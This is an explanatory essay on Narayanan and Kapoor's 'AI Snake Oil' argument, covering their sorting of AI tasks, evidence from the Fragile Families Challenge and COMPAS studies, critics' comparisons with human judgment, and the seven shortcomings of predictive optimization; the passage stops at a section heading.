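# AI Snake Oil: Narayanan and Kapoor's test for AI that cannot work

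## How the test sorts AI applications

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that "artificial intelligence" is a label for several technologies with little in common. They also argue that AI products that forecast what will happen to individual people mostly do not work and probably never will. They call these products AI snake oil, after the sham remedies, and define the term as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". The definition comes from a passage of their 2024 book that Spike reprinted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (2024). They say the first step in identifying snake oil is to work out what kind of task a product performs, because the task limits how accurate any product can be.

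### From a talk to a book

The idea goes back to a talk that Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019, which opened with software that scored job applicants from a thirty-second video. The companies selling it to employers said it assessed body language and speech patterns, not what the applicant said. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan called one such product "essentially an elaborate random number generator". The slide appealed mainly to common sense, but some evidence came later. In a second MIT talk, in April 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, Narayanan described a journalist who uploaded copies of a video to such a tool, once with a bookshelf digitally added to the background, and in another experiment compared scores with and without glasses. The scores changed radically. These were a few informal trials, but a score that changes when a bookshelf is added is not measuring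 the applicant. Narayanan added that in six years none of the vendors had released evidence that their scores predict job performance.

Narayanan put the 2019 slides online expecting perhaps twenty readers. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, as he and Kapoor recalled in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He didn't think he knew enough to write one. Kapoor, who had worked on machine learning at Facebook, joined him after taking a 2020 Princeton course that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matt Salganik on the limits of prediction. Princeton University Press published their book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, in September 2024, and a paperback with a new preface and epilogue in 2025.

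Their argument uses a few technical terms. Training a model means giving a program many past cases and their outcomes, and having it adjust its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known outcomes. The facts recorded about each case are its features, such as a borrower's income, age and past defaults for a loan. A model can do well on its training cases just by memorising them, so researchers judge it on held-out data, which are cases they kept out of training. The score means little without a baseline, a simple method that the model has to beat. For a bail decision, the baseline might be a table that assigns points for age and number of earlier arrests. If a system that uses those two features and ninety-eight others can't beat the table, the extra features haven't improved its predictions.

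### Three kinds of task

In the 2019 talk, Narayanan sorted AI applications into three groups by what limits their accuracy. He called the breakdown crude and incomplete (it omits robotics and game playing).

The first category is perception, which includes recognising songs, matching faces, turning speech into text and diagnosing disease from scans. Each training case has a definite answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person, so more data and computing power reduce errors. Narayanan judged that AI had already reached or passed human accuracy on every task he listed. He included deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images and video, but noted that making them is not purely a perception task.

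The next category is tasks that automate judgment, such as filtering spam, detecting hate speech, grading essays and recommending content. People have a rough sense of what counts as spam, and models are trained on examples to approximate it. But reasonable people disagree about the hard cases, so these systems will always make some errors. Narayanan described this category as "far from perfect, but improving". He said the errors raise a practical problem of due process, namely what recourse someone has when a filter wrongly takes down their post.

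Narayanan called the last group, predicting social outcomes, "fundamentally dubious". It includes forecasts of whether a defendant will reoffend, how an applicant will perform in a job, and which children are at risk. The outcome hasn't happened yet when the software produces its score, and it depends on other people and on luck. Narayanan's stated reason was that "we can't predict the future", which is too broad if taken literally, since forecasters predict tomorrow's weather quite well. His argument therefore depended on the evidence, most of which came from the Fragile Families Challenge, a mass competition in which models with thousands of features per family did hardly better than a four-variable formula.

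Suppose vendors offer a university three products advertised as AI: one transcribes speech, one grades essays and one scores job applicants from video. Anyone can check the transcriber today by playing it a recording and counting the wrong words, and different people will get much the same count. The essay grader can't be checked against an answer key, because two experienced teachers will mark some essays differently. The most the university can ask is that the program disagree with teachers no more than they disagree with one another.

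To check the video scorer, the university would have to score applicants the vendor's model had never seen, hire some of them, wait a year or so, and compare the scores with how the new hires performed. It would also need a simple baseline for comparison, perhaps a rule that gives a few points for relevant experience, and it would learn nothing about the people it turned down. Few buyers will do all that before signing a contract. In a demonstration, the vendor can show that the software follows a face and transcribes speech, perhaps very well, but success at these perception tasks is not evidence that the score predicts job performance.

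### The book's division

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the field differently in the book. Predictive AI forecasts events to guide decisions, generative AI produces text, images or other content on request, and a third part of the book covers the AI that social media companies use to moderate content. The old "social outcomes" group became predictive AI, and part of the judgment group moved into content moderation. The book mostly leaves out perception. Narayanan explained this in 2025 by saying that people stop calling a technology AI once it works reliably, as with speech recognition.

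Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, illustrate how the single label "AI" confuses public debate by imagining a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft. People there argue over whether vehicles are good for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they call car dealers to ask about faster models, and fraudsters do well. ChatGPT and a bank's loan-scoring software differ about as much as these vehicles do. In 2019, Narayanan had already hypothesized that this confusion is why snake oil sells, because companies use the prestige of real achievements such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to promote tools that share only the label. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the term was a marketing term from its first use in a 1950s grant proposal. A reader could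 accept these criticisms of the label and still think that predictive AI works.

The fact that a product works does not mean anyone should use it. In 2019 Narayanan flagged face recognition for ethical concerns that arise *because* it is accurate, and in 2025 he drew a chart with two axes, how well an application works and whether it does harm. He put video-interview scoring in the corner for applications that fail and do harm. Mass surveillance by face recognition is harmful because it works. Allstate's pricing model, one of the book's own cases of predictive AI, arguably belongs in the same category as mass surveillance. In 2013 the insurer proposed using the model to set its Maryland prices. The model produced steep increases for a group in which people over 62 were heavily overrepresented, possibly because they shop around less. Maryland refused the plan as discriminatory. Narayanan and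 Kapoor think the pricing would probably have raised revenue, and they object to it on moral grounds.

### Where the sorting breaks

"Predictive AI" is a loose term. In the book's introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor include forecasts of whether a machine will fail next month. But they are pessimistic because human behaviour is hard to predict, and that reason doesn't apply to machines. Nor do they extend their pessimism to weather. In a chapter overview in their newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge consistent progress in weather forecasting but argue that it cannot carry over to predicting individual lives. The newsletter's *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, from October 2024, defines predictive AI more narrowly, as AI for making decisions about people based on predictions about their future. This definition excludes machinery and weather, which makes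 the claim smaller and easier to defend. When the economist Daron Acemoglu asked in 2025 about a tool that tells a runner when to drink, Narayanan answered that it raised none of his concerns because nobody was exercising power over the runner. That is a moral distinction, and it may not match the distinction between what can and can't be forecast.

Medical applications include both perception and forecasting. Finding a tumour that is already on a scan is perception. Estimating how long a patient will need in hospital is forecasting, and the answer depends on how tissue heals and on circumstances such as whether anyone at home can help. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old whom software judged ready to leave after seventeen days. Her insurance payments stopped on schedule, though she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. A single case like this shows the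 harm a wrong forecast can do, but not how often the forecasts are wrong. Their other medical example is a model that estimated how long kidney recipients would live after a transplant. Its planners abandoned it because of its likely effects rather than its accuracy. It would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed when they were young, and so weakened the incentive to look after one's kidneys. Sorting an application as a medical forecast therefore doesn't settle whether it works, and someone has to check each product on held-out data.

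Language models that screen job applicants fall on both sides of the book's division. When an employer gives a chatbot a stack of résumés and asks for a ranking, the product is generative AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor view broadly positively in the long run, but the use is predictive AI, which they view broadly negatively. The 2019 groups work better here because they are based on the task. Finding out from a résumé whether someone holds a nursing licence is close to perception, deciding whether a cover letter is well written is a judgment, and ranking people by how well they will do in the job is a forecast. Reading text better doesn't reveal who an applicant's manager will be next year or whether the applicant will fall ill, so the verdict should mostly follow the use. A model that reads more of an application might still pick up somewhat more of whatever signal is there, but measuring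 how much would require a test against a baseline.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor called generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable" and its products "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". They submitted the final manuscript in January 2024, and "immature" is hard to defend in late 2026, when agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) modify code and manage databases. "Unreliable" has held up better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put the consistency of outcomes over repeated runs at between 30% and 75%. Those scores sound worse than they are, because the measure is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs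 that succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent that gets a task right four times in five therefore scores only 36% on it. The study did not include the newest models of late 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor were among its authors, so they were testing their own verdict, though the team settled its list of metrics before running the experiments.

Reviewers have mostly liked the book, and *Nature* put it among its ten best of 2024. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* judged that it squarely achieves its aim of helping readers spot snake oil. Boulter (2026), in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, found it largely balanced despite the title, but wanted some discussion of how AI discourages critical thinking. Status-Q's *How to detect AI snake oil* (2019) praised the 2019 slides but wished for more than one example. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* is more critical. It finds the explanations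 clarifying but the politics naive, because police forces and armies may want predictive AI whether or not it works. The psychologist Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, criticizes the book from the opposite direction, objecting that it holds AI to a standard of perfection when the real alternative is human judgment, which is usually worse. Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*, finds the attack on the umbrella term "AI" useful and the critique of business practice excellent, but would divide predictive AI into finer categories and thinks that even modest predictions have value.

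### Two claims about prediction

Collins's last point is relevant because the central claim changed between Narayanan's 2019 talk and the book. In the talk, his "key claim" was that AI forecasts of social outcomes are "not substantially better than manual scoring" based on a handful of facts about each person. In the book, he and Kapoor write that predictive AI "not only does not work today but will likely never work".

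The 2019 claim compares complex models with manual scoring. Narayanan used "manual scoring" to mean something like the demerit points on a driving licence, which serve as a rough forecast of accidents. He presented the claim as falsifiable and said he would change his mind on contrary evidence. Such evidence would be a complex model that clearly beats a short formula at predicting some social outcome on held-out data. The claim doesn't imply that either method is bad, since it would still be true if both were right nine times in ten.

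The 2024 claim is absolute and extends to the future, so a comparison of models isn't enough to support it. It also needs a standard for "working" and a reason to think that no later data or method will meet that standard. If a complex model predicts no better than a simple one, that is some evidence of a limit on accuracy, but it could also mean that nobody recorded the features that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some of these features can't be obtained. They imagine three defendants with the same age, record and family history. One is deeply remorseful, another was wrongly arrested, and the third is eager to finish the job. All three get the same risk score, and the authors see no good way for software to tell them apart. The example explains why such scores are imprecise but doesn't show how imprecise they are.

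The two claims also lead to different advice. In 2019 Narayanan recommended manual scoring rules as just as accurate in most cases and far more transparent, which makes sense only if a few features predict something. Yet on the same closing slide he wrote that AI "can't predict social outcomes", and if nothing can predict them, manual scoring rules are snake oil too. In an interview for Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* he was more careful, saying that snake oil "probably can't work" as advertised and that the difficulty of prediction "doesn't mean we should never use" predictive AI. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor have written fits the reading that a few facts about a person weakly predict outcomes, complex models add little to that, and vendors claim much more. Whether a weak prediction is worth using depends on how weak it is, which researchers have measured for several life outcomes.

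## How well can life outcomes be predicted?

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In his 2019 talk, Narayanan called the Fragile Families Challenge the most rigorous effort he knew of to measure how predictable social outcomes are. He also co-authored the paper that reported its results, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which has more than one hundred authors.

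The Challenge drew on a long-running study of several thousand families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In later rounds they also questioned teachers and the children, gave vocabulary and reading tests, and observed the home. No outside researcher had seen the answers from age 15 when the organisers planned the competition, so the organisers could release some and hold back the rest.

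Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The organisers used some of those families for a public leaderboard and kept 1,591 for the final scoring. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

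The organisers reported accuracy as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome for a held-out family, ŷ is the team's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. Narayanan's impression was that most people expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 leaves 80% of the squared error, and √0.8 is about 0.89, so the typical (root-mean-square) error falls by about 11%. An R² of 0.05 cuts it by about 2.5%. If guessing the average grade for every child typically missed by 0.70 of a grade point, on a scale from 1 to 4, the best of the 160 teams would miss by about 0.63.

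The baseline was an ordinary regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. It came close to the best submission for every outcome and beat many of the others. The teams used different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and averaging them helped little. The size of an error depended mostly on the family. These results make it unlikely that the teams simply chose the wrong algorithm.

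A model with a low R² can still be useful, particularly for predicting rare events. Suppose 50 of 1,000 families will be evicted, and a model flags 100 families as at risk. If 20 of the flagged families and 30 of the other 900 are evicted, the flagged families face six times the risk of the rest, but R² is only about 0.05. A charity with money to help 100 families would find this list useful, but a landlord who turned away everyone on it would be wrong about 80 of them and still miss 30 of the 50 evictions.

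Salganik and colleagues caution that they measured predictability in one setting, with six outcomes and one set of variables. To protect privacy, the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information, either of which might have improved the predictions. But the task was also easier than real forecasting, because teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of other children born at the same time. An agency using such a model on today's nine-year-olds would have to train it on an older generation and hope that little had changed.

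### Why the predictions missed

Some of the organisers then went to ask the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, describe 114 interviews with members of 40 families, whom they chose mostly because the best model had badly over- or underestimated the child's grades. They sort the errors using a standard identity:

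E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X is the recorded features, Y is the outcome and f̂ is the fitted model. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because children with identical records end up with different grades, but a model has to give them all the same prediction. The second term is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with that record. A better algorithm or more training cases can shrink learning error but not irreducible error, which shrinks only if the task changes, for example by recording different features.

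The researchers found several sources of irreducible error through the interviews. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a settled childhood, but after the last survey wave that the model could use, her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. In other cases, the relevant facts were already present by age 9, but the survey questions didn't capture them. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents took the family in. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but this didn't convey that the two fought physically and that her mother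 sometimes threw her out.

These explanations came after the fact, and almost any child's life contains some event that could account for bad grades. The researchers guarded against this a little by not telling the lead interviewer the child's predicted or actual grades. Their more useful result is perhaps that they did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

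The interviews can't show how much of the error was irreducible, and whether more data would help depends partly on that. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) point out in an earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, that "more data" can mean more cases, more features or both. More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error, while more features reduce irreducible error but can make learning harder. With more of both, total error can fall or rise, depending on whether the added cases are enough to learn from the added features. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 possible weights to estimate, and the Challenge had only 2,121 training families. A good part of the failure could therefore be learning error. The researchers expect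 low predictability to be normal for survey data like theirs, except when the time gap is very short or a person's past outcome is a good guide to the next one.

National registers offer far more cases. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a Danish model that handles the recorded events of a person's life roughly as a language model handles the words of a text. One version estimates whether someone will die within four years, and its developers report that it beats existing models by a wide margin. Such a result could count against Narayanan's 2019 claim, although death depends on the state of the body in a way that eviction doesn't. A fair test would compare life2vec with a short formula using facts such as age and sex.

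Accuracy figures for such models can also mislead. The developers resampled their data so that deaths and survivals were about equally common. Suppose a model gets 80% of each group right, and that in the real population 20 people in 1,000 die. It would flag 16 of those 20, along with 196 people who survive, so only about one flagged person in thirteen would die. Predicting survival for everyone would be more accurate, at 98%. The problem is less serious for the research uses listed in the model's documentation, such as exploring how life events relate to outcomes.

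### Scores that are too good

Political scientists have reported near-perfect prediction of civil wars, which seem at least as complex as a child's grades. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) searched for studies that predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared complete code and data. They found 12. Four claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Those four, all from leading journals, contained leakage, meaning that training or testing used information a forecaster would not have had, which inflated the score.

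The mistakes were easy to make. Country records have gaps, which researchers fill with estimates based on the values they do have. One team filled the gaps in its training and test data together, which leaked information between the two. Two more teams reused a dataset that already had this kind of fault. The fourth used features that were close stand-ins for civil war. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four studies. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The leaks probably favoured the complex models because those models can pick up faint traces of the answer that logistic regression misses.

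Kapoor and Narayanan also gathered 20 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which together reported errors affecting 329 papers. In one medical example, a model that predicted high blood pressure included the use of blood-pressure drugs as a feature. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found problems, so the count is not an error rate, and many of the affected fields have nothing to do with social outcomes. The errors are still a reason to prefer tests like the Challenge, where the people building the models never had access to the test answers. Small samples also make accuracy estimates uncertain. One civil-war study had only 11 outbreaks in its test data, and its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

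### Re-arrest and the COMPAS tool

The other main example in Narayanan's talk was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, of Dartmouth College, compared it with people recruited online. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS was 65.2% accurate on 1,000 defendants from Florida, measured over two years. The recruits, who saw only a short description of each defendant's age, sex and criminal history, reached 67% when the researchers pooled their answers. A logistic regression that used only age and number of earlier convictions was also 67% accurate. The difference between COMPAS and the regression is best read as a tie, because Narayanan's slide gives margins of error of one point for COMPAS and two for the regression.

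The same slide described 65% as "slightly better than random". *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports that 3,743 of the 7,214 people in the full Florida data had no recorded reoffence within two years, so always guessing "no" would be right 51.9% of the time. COMPAS makes about 35 errors per hundred people, compared with 48 for the constant guess, a reduction of a little over a quarter. "Modestly better" would be a fairer description. Still, 65% accuracy is consistent with the Challenge's results. If half of all defendants reoffend and a tool's "yes" and "no" forecasts are each right 65% of the time, converting those forecasts into probabilities of 65% and 35% gives an R² of 0.09.

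The number of features COMPAS uses is disputed. Dressel and Farid said it uses 137, and Narayanan repeated the number. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. If so, the comparison is between two fairly short formulas and is weaker evidence about complex models than the slide implied. Bansak's *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2019) offers a cleaner comparison. Bansak fitted a logistic regression and a more complex model, boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), to the same seven features. The complex model gave slightly more reliable probabilities.

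Bansak focused mainly on the human predictions, which make the original result look weaker. Individual recruits were right between 38% and 80% of the time, with an average of 62%. Only pooling 20 people's predictions for each defendant raised this to 67%. The pooled crowd was also overconfident. The share of recruits who predicted a reoffence was a poor guide to the actual chance that a defendant would reoffend, while both statistical models gave probabilities much closer to the real rates. A judge who wants to treat a 30% risk differently from a 60% risk needs accurate probabilities.

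Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then changed two conditions. Dressel and Farid had told their recruits after every answer whether it was right, which judges are never told, and had used data in which almost half of the defendants were re-arrested. In three other datasets, where re-arrest or a return to prison was less common, people did consistently worse than the algorithms. For violent crime, with a re-arrest rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, no better than always guessing "no", while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

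Lin and colleagues also measured how well each method ranks people by risk. In one dataset, they gave the recruits and a logistic regression ten additional facts about each person, such as details of work, education and drug use. The half of the group that the recruits thought riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than a random half. The half that the regression ranked riskiest contained 80%, and the half that an existing risk checklist ranked riskiest contained 74%. The extra facts did little for the recruits' ranking but improved the regression's, so a simple model was enough to make use of the richer data here. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results.

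### Better than whom?

Critics say the book compares AI with the wrong thing. In a November 2024 Goodreads review, the economist Jason Furman complained that Narayanan and Kapoor attack machine bail decisions without asking how well judges do with limited time and information. He found Narayanan and Kapoor "overly fatalistic about prediction", since a forecast can do better than chance and include an honest estimate of its uncertainty. Inzlicht makes a similar argument about graduate admissions. He would have a committee score each applicant on criteria such as grades, research experience and writing, give each score a fixed weight, and admit the applicants with the highest totals.

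In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared experts' judgments with statistical rules given the same information, and found that the rules were seldom worse and often better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces this research to its start in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess scored 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1 and added them up. The rule's predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule had to classify everyone.

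Later reviews found similar results. Recht reports one of 136 predictions, in which mechanical rules beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases and roughly matched them in 48%. Experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a second review, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% of cases and experts in 10%.

Recht thinks the way researchers score predictions nearly guarantees this outcome. If a share *q* of people with the same recorded facts reoffend, and predictions are scored by average squared error, the best single prediction for the group is *q*, which is a statistic. An expert who departs from it has to identify exceptions correctly often enough to make up for the mistakes. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person would take the injury into account, unlike a statistical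 table, but such cases are apparently too rare, or experts see exceptions too often where there are none, for this to change the average. A badly built or outdated formula could still do worse than an expert, and Recht warns that statistical rules become outdated as populations change.

Experts may still improve predictions in particular cases. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for groups of patients whom no algorithm of a given type could tell apart, and checked whether doctors could. In a chest X-ray task, the algorithms were better on average, but a doctor's opinion improved the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, who could be identified in advance. Reading an X-ray is a perception task, so the figure may not apply to parole or hiring.

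Narayanan had conceded most of this before anyone reviewed the book. A note on his 2019 slides, which he left out of the talk, says that in many domains simple formulas predict better than experts with years of training, because people given the same facts reach very different answers. Burgess's tally and Inzlicht's weighted admissions scores are both manual scoring rules, which is what Narayanan recommended. Adding up 21 ones and zeros was often enough to beat an expert, so beating one is weak evidence for a complex model. The critics have a better case in bail decisions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' decisions with a machine-learning model could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase in crime. That estimate still compares the model with judges, so a buyer would also want to know how much of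 the gain a points table could deliver.

The critics have a stronger case against the book's claim that predictive AI "does not work". A formula that removes a quarter of the errors in forecasting re-arrest works in the ordinary sense of the word, and so does one that identifies a half of the population that accounts for 80% of future returns to prison. The tests have not produced a complex model that predicts social outcomes much better than a simple one. The Challenge had too few families to rule out such a model conclusively, and training on millions of people might yet produce one.

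## Why a good prediction can still make a bad decision

If someone did build a model that forecast re-arrest or job performance far better than any points table, a court or an employer would still have to decide what to do about each person. That decision could be wrong even when the forecast was right. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) argues that this happens so regularly that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

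### One admissions rule in four

Predictive optimization has three parts. A system uses machine learning, it predicts a future outcome for an individual, and an institution makes a decision about that individual on the strength of the prediction. Wang and colleagues illustrate the definition with four ways for a college to choose its students:

- Staff write a rule that admits applicants with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity. The rule involves no machine learning.
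- A model learns from the past decisions of admissions officers. It imitates their judgment and doesn't forecast anything.
- A model ranks high schools by how well their pupils are likely to do at college, and the college admits students from certain schools. The forecast is about schools, not individuals.
- A model predicts each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year, and the college picks applicants with high predictions. Only this one is predictive optimization.

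This approach appeals to officials because they need only name an outcome, and the model finds the rule. In practice, the category's boundaries are unclear. A regression on two features is technically machine learning but hardly differs from a points table, and a judge may treat a risk score as one factor among several. Wang and colleagues accept this and say their criticisms apply more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition. COMPAS, which advises a judge, therefore fits less closely than the lender Upstart, which says it fully automates 73% of its loans.

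### Seven shortcomings

Wang and colleagues list seven shortcomings, in roughly the order in which a developer would meet them.

A model trained on court records estimates how often similar defendants reoffended under the decisions that courts made at the time. It doesn't estimate what would have happened under a different decision, so the developer is wrong to start by assuming that a forecast is enough to decide what the institution should do. If a judge sets a higher bail because of a high score, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. Similarly, two students may have the same high risk of dropping out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Extra tutoring might keep the first student enrolled, but it wouldn't help the second.

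Next, the developer needs a recorded outcome to predict. Courts care about crime (the construct), but nobody has a full record of crimes, so the model predicts re-arrest (the target). Police arrest some groups more readily than others, so even a model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would reproduce that difference. The accuracy figures for COMPAS have the same limitation because they measure how well it predicts re-arrest.

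An institution may also use a model under different conditions from those that produced the training data. One hospital model predicted that patients with asthma were at low risk. These patients did well because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that used the scores to withhold that care would have removed the reason for the low risk. Lenders have a related problem because they have default data only for people they lent to.

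Accuracy is the fourth problem. In 2017 Epic, a large American health-software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals used the tool, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of predicting social outcomes, but it is better evidence against trusting a vendor's own figures. Sepsis is a bodily process, and other sepsis tools have done better. Liu and colleagues cite one that increased treatment and another whose introduction was followed by lower mortality.

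Errors also fall unequally on different groups, and some of this inequality is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a score has two levels, and in every group 60% of "high" defendants and 20% of "low" defendants are re-arrested. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people score high. Of the 600 who are never re-arrested, 200 had a high score, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, only 200 of 1,000 score high, and 80 of the 720 who are never re-arrested had a high score, a rate of 11%. A given score means the same chance of re-arrest in both groups, but people who are never re-arrested are three times as likely to get a high score in group A. Narayanan (2026) recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that ProPublica found nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants in COMPAS. The same arithmetic applies to a manual scoring rule, so it is no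 reason to prefer one to machine learning.

People also need a way to challenge mistakes. From 2013 the Netherlands used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, which led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not correct. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes staff, which reduces the savings vendors promise. The Dutch case is a strong argument for appeals, but the system may not meet the paper's definition, because fraud that has already happened is arguably not a future outcome.

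Finally, people adapt to the system. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer helps them. Borrowers can raise a credit score by taking out a store card, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

### Eight cases and 56 cells

To see how widespread these problems are, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 news articles, papers, reports and data-science contests and listed 47 applications. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter post *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* calls these "real-world applications", but the paper calls them "potential" ones because a public dataset or a suggestion in an academic paper was enough for inclusion. The team then studied eight closely, checking each against all seven shortcomings, which gives 56 cells. They marked a cell as full if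 earlier research had shown the problem in that particular system, and as partial if the evidence came from a similar system or the team supplied its own argument.

| System | What the institution cares about | What the model predicts | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court | 6 | 1 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeat referrals within two years | 6 | 1 |
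| HireVue | Job performance | Varies by job, such as sales | 3 | 4 |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies by college, such as enrolment next autumn | 2 | 5 |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether reviewers judged a user to be at high risk | 2 | 5 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | 2 | 5 |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | 1 | 6 |
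| SCOR Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | 0 | 7 |

The paper's main finding is that none of the 56 cells is empty. Only 22 are full, though, and COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of those. Allegheny County uses its tool to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Its developers first compared its accuracy, 77% on one measure, to that of a mammogram, but later found that leakage had inflated their estimates. The training data cover people who use public services, so they include less about a parent who pays for private therapy than about one who relies on the county. Other researchers found a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the tool recommended investigation. A glitch also produced wrong scores for some families, who had no way of finding out.

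The evidence is much thinner for the other six systems. Some partial marks do seem to mean weak evidence, although Wang and colleagues say they reflect secrecy and a lack of research rather than weak evidence. For example, Velogica and Facebook get partial marks for limits to prediction because neither company has published accuracy figures. That is a good reason to demand the figures, but it doesn't show that the predictions are poor.

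The team picked the eight cases for their severity and wide use, and required that each be still in use and well enough documented to criticise. Critics of high-stakes systems produce the documentation, so the sample probably leans towards systems with known faults. Requiring current use has the opposite effect, since it leaves out failures that institutions have already dropped. We can't use eight cases chosen this way to estimate what share of all such systems fail. Any argument for generalising has to rest on the mechanisms of failure, several of which (imperfect targets and selective data, for example) would be hard for any developer to avoid entirely.

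### Who has to prove what

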